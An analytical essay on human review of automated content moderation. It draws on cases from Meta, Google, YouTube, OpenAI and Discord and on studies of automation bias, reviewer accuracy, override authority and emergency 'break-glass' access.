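Holding content for review can also do harm. In January 2026 the law professor Stephen Vladeck recorded a TikTok video disputing the American government's claim that immigration agents could enter homes without a judge's warrant. *Social media as state media* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that, by Vladeck's account, the video was still "under review" nine hours later. His account doesn't establish why TikTok held the video, but nine hours is a substantial part of the time in which a comment on that week's news is useful.

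A platform therefore needs some evidence before it holds anything. If it is 10% confident that an account belongs to a violator, holding the account during the review is better than leaving it active only if a violator would do harm of more than 19 that day. The hold also has to work as intended, and a later section explains why it didn't at the chat service Discord.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

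In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Oversight Board upheld the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026, finding that the posts were credible threats to shoot her and encouraged others to do so.

The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached the decision. Nobody at Meta reviewed the threats promptly. The journalist complained to employees she knew, and they escalated her complaint twice. The first time, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It identified the threats and disabled the account only after the second escalation. The Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. It added that the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier penalties might have changed his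 behaviour.

The danger in this case came from the delay before anyone reviewed the posts, so the case is not evidence against a hold. If software had hidden the bullseye posts and paused the account when they appeared, the journalist would have been safer on Instagram while a person decided whether to ban the account.

Meta had few penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. It had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, a feature Instagram offers only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which a user can look at Instagram but not post, as a penalty for proven violations. The same mode would also serve as a hold while a case is open.

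The decision drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who had lost their own accounts. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these complaints anecdotal, and they can't show how often this happens because the commenters chose to write in. The Board's conclusion about appeals doesn't depend on the number of complaints. It wrote that an appeal is ineffective if the software that made the decision repeats it on the same information.

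The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire". It also wants companies to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially for "one and done" violations, where a single post can end an account. This is narrower than the EFF's call for people to decide appeals generally, since software could still handle an obvious spammer's appeal. But somebody has to decide which cases are edge cases, and those that software gets wrong with high confidence won't look like edge cases.

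The Board made no formal recommendations in this case for Meta to accept or reject. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered guiding principles to the whole industry and said it expected to issue formal recommendations in later account cases. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* correctly reported that there were no formal recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, however, reported that the Board "recommended" a dashboard for users, and both Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* and Meta's own statement referred to recommendations.

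Constantin reports that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle the appeals. He describes the refusal Hanson received as automated. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. The newer software may therefore not have made the original mistakes, but that doesn't explain why the appeals failed to correct them.

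### The father whom Google reported

Human review before an irreversible action is not enough if the reviewer lacks the facts needed to settle the case. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his toddler's swollen groin in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone backed up the photographs to Google, where a classifier built to recognise previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Google's process then called for a human moderator to confirm that the pictures met the legal definition of abuse material. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photographs, and it reported him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

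Within a week the San Francisco police were searching Mark's Google data under warrants that covered his messages, photographs, internet searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to tell Mark but couldn't, because Mark's phone number and email address were both provided by Google and no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He appealed to Google again and included the police report, but the appeal failed, and Google later told him it was permanently deleting the account.

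Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought probably showed a family morning he had wanted to remember. Google stood by its decision, and by its ban of a father in Houston whom the police had cleared after he showed them his messages to a paediatrician.

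In both cases the evidence that mattered was outside the image. The calculation above assumes that review is accurate, but a moderator who sees only the image the classifier flagged has little chance of correcting this kind of error. Mark explained the infection in his first appeal, within days of the ban. Google could have asked for the doctor's messages then and kept the account locked until it had checked them.

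Google could not have delayed all action until it had asked Mark, because American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and a warning could give a real abuser time to destroy evidence. But it could have made the report and locked the account without deleting its contents, then reconsidered when the police closed the case. It could also have let Mark keep his phone number. Losing it locked him out of accounts at other companies that sent security codes there.

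Nobody knows how common such mistakes are. Google disabled over 270,000 accounts for child abuse material in 2021, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 270 people. The EFF cites LinkedIn's finding that, of 75 accounts reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021, manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31. This is a small sample from one company, but LinkedIn was matching files against known images, which should be the easiest kind of detection. The EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, in which 75% had shared images without malicious intent, for reasons such as outrage, but this does not show that the software misidentified the images.

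### Footage that a court might need

In January 2014, a barrel bomb destroyed a bakery in al-Bab, and a Syrian activist named Abdulsalam photographed the aftermath. He uploaded the pictures to Facebook within hours, partly to keep them safe. Seven months later, Facebook removed them after users complained about the gore, according to The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017). By then the Islamic State had burned his office and the hard drive with his other copies. A Human Rights Watch researcher investigating attacks on bakeries said that such pictures could have become important evidence at a trial.

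Automation made the losses much larger. In the summer of 2017 YouTube introduced a system to find extremist and violent videos, and almost overnight it shut down 900 groups and individuals who were documenting the Syrian war. Human Rights Watch later rechecked 5,396 social media items it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. The Economist (2020) reported an estimate by the Syrian Archive, which collects evidence of atrocities, that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued were no longer available. Some uploaders may have deleted their own videos, so the archive's figure isn't a count of wrongful removals. Neither count includes anything that software removed before an investigator saw it.

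The problem has persisted through several generations of software. For the BBC's *AI* (2023), journalists uploaded four videos of civilians killed by Russian troops near Kyiv to Instagram and YouTube. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube first restricted the same three to adults, as its exception for war footage allows, but removed them ten minutes later. It rejected an appeal that described them as evidence of war crimes.

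The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* describes two Instagram users who, in February 2026, posted videos of bodies in a Tehran hospital and in the morgues of Mashhad after the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters. Both users added warnings and explained why they were posting. Meta removed the videos, then admitted its mistake when the Board raised the cases and restored them behind a warning screen, for adults only. One of the users had hoped to help families find their dead, and restoring the videos later could do little for a family that had been searching in February.

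A warning screen is the obvious provisional measure for footage like this and for the air-strike photograph. It protects most viewers from shock while a reviewer works out the purpose of the post. It works less well for propaganda, whose intended audience will click through. Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should promptly remove material that could incite violence.

Even then, a platform can remove a video from view without destroying it. Henrik Attorps, a Swedish prosecutor, used YouTube videos and Facebook data to convict a former Syrian rebel of taking part in the execution of prisoners. The Facebook data came from an account that no longer existed. Attorps told The Intercept that removals worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen. A sealed copy would preserve the evidence for prosecutors while keeping the video out of public view.

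The usual retention periods are too short for this purpose. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that it would preserve removed content for 90 days after a valid request, but war crimes investigations often begin years after the events. International investigators also can't compel companies to hand over material. Human Rights Watch proposes an independent body to store possible evidence, partly modelled on the American centre that receives child abuse reports. Such an archive would hold pictures of victims who never agreed to it, and YouTube says it must respect the wishes of whoever posted a video. These are good reasons to limit access to the archive, but they don't justify letting possible evidence be lost as a side effect of moderation.

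Volunteers already do some of this work. Imad, a Syrian pharmacist seeking asylum, needed to prove that he had been at the scene of a bombing in Aleppo, but the online footage was gone. Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that archives such material, had saved three videos of the attack, according to the BBC.

### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada over violent content. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

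O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that, from what the company could see at the time, it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. In the first press reports, CP24 (2026) quoted OpenAI confirming that staff had considered a referral, and CGTN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that employees had debated it.

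British Columbia's government makes a more serious allegation in a lawsuit it filed in California in September. It alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that claim. If it is true, the system found the right case and sent it to people who understood it, but the company's leadership overruled them.

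Holding the case for a day would not have changed much, because OpenAI had about eight months between the ban and the attack to review it carefully. In hindsight, its error was requiring too much evidence before acting. The ban didn't stop further use either, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

Mark's case shows that a police referral can't be fully undone, but a shooting can't be undone either. Suppose an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, and calling the police has a one in ten chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise happen. The company should then refer anyone who has more than about a 1% chance of carrying one out. Among people with a 1% chance, police would visit 99 who were never going to attack anybody for each one who was. For some of them, such as a novelist or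 a teenager in distress, the visit could be frightening or dangerous. OpenAI's requirement of credible and imminent planning protects those people, but it will miss an attacker who never types a date or a target.

OpenAI has since lowered its requirement. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred this account under the new criteria, but that is easy to say now that the outcome is known. A fair test would also count the people OpenAI refers to the police who turn out to be harmless. Publishing that number would be a good way for OpenAI to meet its commitment to be transparent about its reporting to the police.

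The conversations have been secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers faced an ambiguous case or a clear warning. A California judge has now ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

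## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

A person checked Mark's photographs for Google and confirmed the software's mistake. The cost calculations so far assumed that reviewers are either always right or wrong in one case in ten, regardless of the machine's verdict. In practice, many reviewers are wrong more often than that, and seeing the machine's verdict beforehand influences their decisions.

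### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A moderator who sees that the software has marked the air-strike photograph as mockery may agree before reading the caption properly. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that was right. Psychologists call a general reluctance to take advice from software "algorithm aversion".

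Suppose the machine is right with probability *p*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong verdicts and overturns a share *d* of its right ones. After the review,

accuracy = *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Review therefore improves accuracy only when *p* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*). For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct verdicts, that threshold is about 91%. This reviewer raises the accuracy of a machine that is right 80% of the time to 86%, but lowers the accuracy of a machine that is right 95% of the time to about 93%, because the reviewer then overturns more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

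Both mistakes appeared in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

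About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The professionals were as ready to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who saw the generic model's grades favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

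Yet the professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time, and as a group they earned no more than people without a model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how often people followed the advice, but the advice still reversed the direction of discrimination even though people usually ignored it.

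Other studies have found people far more compliant. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 Americans screening job applicants mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, even when the bias was moderate. Norton (2026) reports research in which recruiters followed AI's biased hiring recommendations 90% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that the Joint Research Centre had its professionals state their own preferences first, then showed them a table of their answers. That may have made them stick to their own views, but every participant went through this step, so the results can't show whether it mattered.

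### Is the person better than the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. So the AI usually helped the people, but in many of the experiments one of the two would have done better alone.

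The result depends on who is better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows the contrast well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
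| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble a moderator's work.

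For content moderation, the answer may change as models improve. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared professional reviewers with multimodal language models, which can process video as well as text. The reviewers had higher F1 scores than every model on all three subjects tested. But on one subject, death, injury and military conflict, Gemini 2.0 Flash already found 95% of the violations, and the reviewers found 96%. Meta now says its systems make fewer mistakes than people. If that is true of a particular policy, having a person check every decision under it could easily make the results worse.

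An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges' legal task was to release most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. They overruled the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

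Measuring whether the judges were right is difficult because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released defendants similar to those strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used the outcomes of these released defendants to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge would look unskilled simply for releasing more people.

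At equal release rates, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They apparently made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant released before trial had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The evidence for these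 explanations is less firm than the comparison with the algorithm.

A platform could run a similar comparison more easily than a court can, by assigning cases to reviewers at random and later having experts judge a sample of both the overrides and the agreements. This would work best for policies with checkable answers, such as impersonation.

### Doctors who dismiss warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, for instance because the patient has an allergy, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such overrides. Doctors dismissed between 46% and 96% of the warnings. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those decisions appropriate, depending on the study. They generally found allergy overrides appropriate but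 often found kidney-related ones inappropriate.

The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 warnings, and only 85 of the 289 overrides that the researchers checked were appropriate. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time but missed all 28 relevant alerts. The study chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so 7.3% is probably too low for alerts in general.

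A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are careless or that the software is poor, and often both are true. In the kidney study, prescribers who had received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while those who had received fewer overrode an average of 70%. This fits alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because so many are useless, but doctors who often prescribe these drugs may also know them better. All five studies in the review that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

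Moderators face a similar problem when most of the flags in their queue are false, and so do people who must approve every step an AI agent takes (see the later section on agents). Telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to solve it. Poly and colleagues suggest revising the software to produce fewer alerts, starting with the types that doctors nearly always dismiss for good reason.

### What experiments with language models add

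Newer experiments suggest that the form of the machine's advice matters more than older averages implied. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 ordinary users, not moderators, report illegal posts on a mock social network and pick the provision of German law that each post broke. One group had no help. A language model gave a second group a single suggestion with a short reason, and a third group arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

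| Form of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped people resist bad advice but added about half a minute. The gap in the first column is small enough to be due to chance. The most harmful suggestions were near misses, such as citing the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. People more often noticed when the suggested law was irrelevant. The arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports or lead them to choose milder action when the AI suggested too broad a provision.

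People given a single suggestion corrected 46% of the AI's errors (*c* in the earlier formula) and abandoned 13.3% of its correct answers (*d*). At those rates, they would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 78% of the time. For people given arguments, the limit is about 80%. Trained moderators would presumably do better than these users, but a company can't know by how much until it measures the same two rates.

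People can help a machine that is more accurate than they are overall if they review the cases where they do better than it does. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. A majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' majority for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

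The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance on the sentences sent to people. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that the raters were right about 85% of the time on the hard sentences. This is the best evidence here for combining escalation with human review, but the gain came from a majority vote, so a platform with one reviewer per case would probably gain less.

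Explanations can also save professional moderators a little time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), moderators worked 1.34 seconds faster per post, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, with no loss of accuracy when software highlighted the harmful parts and displayed the reason they were harmful. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to point out relevant details that an existing recommendation had missed. They rewarded it only when those details would allow a better decision than the recommendation alone. They report that this improved people's decisions in a preregistered study of content moderation.

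When the right answer is a matter of judgment, a machine's suggestions can change what counts as correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in conversations about health and local politics, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions saved no time, but most people who saw them felt more confident. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed. Language models scored higher when the researchers graded them against those labels.

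The same thing would happen at a platform that measured its software by how often reviewers agreed with its decisions after seeing them. If reviewers rarely disagreed, the software would look excellent. To avoid this, the people who supply the correct answers have to judge the posts without seeing the software's decisions.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He says such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will check the results, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes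 that agencies justify the algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green extends the criticism to companies and to supposedly "meaningful" human involvement. According to Hindi's *Green* (2025), he has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases and little time. Mark's case fits the argument well. A moderator had looked at the photographs, so Google could defend its decision by citing what its reviewers had seen, although they had never seen the nurse's request.

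One reply is that Green's evidence shows bad oversight rather than a general human inability to correct a machine's mistakes. Some bail judges beat the algorithm, and Google DeepMind's raters beat the AI on the sentences that were hard for it. Green's proposal would let an agency present such evidence. The main disagreement is over who has to prove what before the system goes live.

Vaccaro and colleagues note that where law or ethics rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare people and algorithms together with people working alone, and by that measure the combination usually did better. An official who supervises an algorithm imperfectly may still decide better than the same official would alone. This argument doesn't hold if the algorithm introduces a new kind of error, as the generic hiring model did when it turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

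Oversight may also have purposes other than accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the European Union's AI law is also meant to protect fundamental rights. In hiring, the company selling a system and the employer using it may disagree about what is fair, so there may be no agreed correct outcome to measure the reviewer against. It is then very hard to prove that automation bias occurred, and equally hard to prove that the oversight worked. Pointing to these other purposes therefore leaves Green's worry about false reassurance largely unanswered.

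The Joint Research Centre took a position close to Green's. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the hiring experiment, warned that human oversight alone may even perpetuate discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues want institutions to monitor outcomes and review overrides instead of relying on individual overseers. A platform could answer much of Green's objection by publishing how many of the machine's errors its reviewers correct and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. A platform that doesn't know these figures has little basis for presenting its reviewers as a safeguard.

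### What helps a reviewer

Five conditions seem likely to make review more useful, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Enough time for each case | Indirect |
| Information the machine lacks or has not used | Good, though from few studies |
| The reviewer's own judgment recorded first | Yes, mostly outside moderation |
| Authority to disagree | Partial; incentives affect how often people follow advice |
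| Feedback on past decisions | Little |

None of the experiments above tested the effect of time alone. In the study of illegal posts, people who saw arguments for and against took longer and resisted bad advice better, but they also had different information. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. More time might have helped them, but only if they had used it to question the defendant.

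There is firmer evidence that information helps reviewers, both from the sentence-checking experiment and from *ComplLLM*. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which an algorithm's predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. For a moderator, that context might be the thread above a reply or the photographer's explanation in an appeal.

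Recording the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's can reduce overreliance, according to earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues cite. It also keeps the two judgments independent, which matters because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which pooling the answers of doctors and AI models was more accurate than using either alone. Asking for the reviewer's judgment first takes longer, so a platform might do it only for permanent bans and reports to the police. Doing so would also give the platform a record of how often the machine's verdict changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

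Formal authority to overrule a machine may have little effect if disagreeing is risky for the reviewer. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who could share the blame with the algorithm. Moderators can likewise share the blame for a mistake only if they agreed with the software.

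More public scrutiny does not necessarily improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

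Feedback in these jobs is often missing or one-sided. A bail judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but never learns whether a detained one would have come to court. A moderator may learn that a post left online caused an outcry, but won't hear about a wrongful removal unless the user appeals. People who learn only about their lenient mistakes tend to become stricter. Platforms can correct this by adding cases with known answers to the review queue, as the next section explains.

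As Google DeepMind's raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and assistance that included the AI's opinion began to make them worse at rating. If a company tests its review screen only on new staff, the screen may later mislead its most experienced reviewers.

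## How should a human override take effect, and what should be recorded?

In the early summer of 2026, staff at the chat service Discord cleared about 8,400 accounts that its software had wrongly flagged, but the accounts stayed banned. Even a well-informed reviewer who overrules the software can't help a user if the system that imposed the penalty never carries out the decision.

### The accounts Discord cleared but didn't restore

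Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Some matches are false, so a member of the Trust & Safety team is supposed to check each one, and the system should only pause the user's uploads during that check. According to the company's statement, which donn reposted on a forum in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a bug banned the accounts instead, then stopped the system from lifting the bans when staff cleared them.

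The flagged pictures included chessboards, spreadsheets and game images, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) quotes a user who said Discord had permanently suspended their account over a Minecraft screenshot, alleging it was child sexual abuse material.

Discord counted around 8,200 accounts mistakenly banned by a bug between May and the start of July, and another 200 on the weekend of 4 and 5 July. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes an apology from Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, who said everyone affected was now unbanned. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a community note on X, a correction written by other users, disputed this. The note doesn't establish how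 many accounts were still banned, and some of them may have had other problems.

There were about 100 bans a day that weekend, which was not unusually high. If the earlier bans were spread evenly, they came to between 130 and 240 a day, depending on when in May the bug appeared. But Vishnevskiy said the weekend's bans were over grid-like images, while the earlier ones involved other harmless pictures. Users who had all posted grids could compare their cases and see a pattern. Before that, each banned user knew of only one strange case, and 8,400 accounts are about one in 24,000 of Discord's monthly users, too few to stand out in its overall figures.

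Windows Central found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. By Discord's account, no reviewer did.

The simplest check would have been to compare each decision with the account's status afterward. It is a mismatch if a case is marked "uploads paused" but the account is banned, or if a case is marked "cleared" but the account is still banned an hour later. The daily count of mismatches should be zero, and at Discord it would probably have passed 100 on the first full day.

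A company can also test the whole process with its own test account. Staff add a harmless picture to the matching bank, upload it from that account, clear the resulting flag and check whether the account can post again. A single appeal against a ban from someone whose account staff have already cleared is also enough reason to investigate, because the ban should already have been lifted.

All these checks find the fault only after somebody has been banned. To prevent such bans, the account system could reject any permanent ban that lacks the number of a case in which a person approved it. Discord says it is working on better safeguards, but its statement doesn't describe them.

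### What an override has to settle

Suppose a platform with a removal threshold of 0.90 takes down the air-strike photograph, which scored 0.91, and puts a strike on the account. The photographer appeals, and a reviewer concludes that the caption criticises the bombing.

A reviewer's authority to overrule the software should depend on how much damage a wrong override could do. Anyone on the appeals team might be allowed to restore a single post, but only someone more senior should be able to exempt an account from a rule. A reviewer who confirmed the original removal shouldn't decide the appeal.

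Overrides can also make the outcome stricter, as when a reviewer removes a post that the classifier had passed. One person can usually lift a penalty, since the platform can impose it again, but a permanent ban should need two people. Reviewers also need more choices than yes or no. For example, under the sample policy, the photograph should go back up with a warning screen added.

Suppose a reviewer restores a photographer's post that was wrongly removed for mocking the victim in the picture. The override covers only that post, because someone else may have posted the same picture with a caption that does mock the victim. If the removal also added the picture to a bank of known violations, the matching software will take the photographer's post down again until someone deletes that entry.

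Some overrides cover a whole class of cases. Meta's "technical corrections" exempt a particular account from enforcement of a particular rule. Meta cites reputable publishers whose frequent posting triggers its spam classifier. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, says the company was applying about a thousand of these corrections a day. Different teams had been able to grant them independently, and Meta admitted that some accounts had collected enough to escape many kinds of enforcement. Each exemption may have been sensible on its own, so a platform needs a single register where anyone granting a new one can see those the account already has.

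A class override should also expire. Listings in Meta's cross-check programme generally lapsed after a year unless renewed, although those for politicians and governments had no default end date. A shorter period often makes sense. Meta says it might list an Olympic athlete for the Games and remove the entry soon afterwards.

Second approval is most valuable for these broad overrides, because one mistake affects many cases while the extra check takes no more work than it would for a single post. The Oversight Board recommended that at least two employees, from different teams, approve each new cross-check listing. Meta described the recommendation as partly implemented but declined to add the second person, saying this would take staff away from urgent work and that it sometimes has to list an account quickly. It relies on training, quality checks and yearly audits instead. Since waiting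 for a second approval could be too slow in urgent cases, one employee could list the account for two days while a colleague decides whether to extend it. Meta does involve several teams in technical corrections.

The last step is to carry the override to every system that acted on the original decision. For the photograph, the platform has to restore the post, cancel the strike, lift any limits the strike triggered, correct the matching bank and tell the photographer. If the removal has already entered the classifier's training data as an example of a violation, somebody has to change that label, or the next version will learn the mistake. An override may also have to reach other organisations. Google reported Mark to the American clearing house for child abuse reports, and restoring his account would not have corrected that report.

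### Emergency access

Sometimes the person with the right authority is unavailable. "Break-glass" access lets someone else take an action that normally needs higher authority or a second approval, on condition that others review it afterwards. The name comes from alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break but not without being noticed. Hospitals use the same idea for medical records. A doctor who normally has no right to open a patient's file can do so in an emergency by giving a reason, and the hospital later checks whether the reason was good.

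When a faulty rule suspends users by mistake, as Twitter's did over the word "Memphis", an engineer on duty at night should be able to switch it off without waiting for the policy team. An emergency can also require stricter enforcement. After the Christchurch attack, for example, a platform might have needed to block a new version of the gunman's video before anyone could approve a change to the filter.

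Emergency access should unlock only reversible actions, such as suspending a rule, pausing automatic penalties or hiding posts. Erasing an account can wait until working hours. The access should expire automatically after a few hours, and using it should immediately alert several people, including someone outside the engineer's team.

Someone other than the person who broke the glass should conduct the later review within a day or two. The reviewer checks whether there was a real emergency and whether the action went further than it had to. Switching off the "Memphis" rule would stop new suspensions but not lift the existing ones, so somebody has to find those accounts and restore them. Somebody also has to run another scan for real violations that got through while the rule was off.

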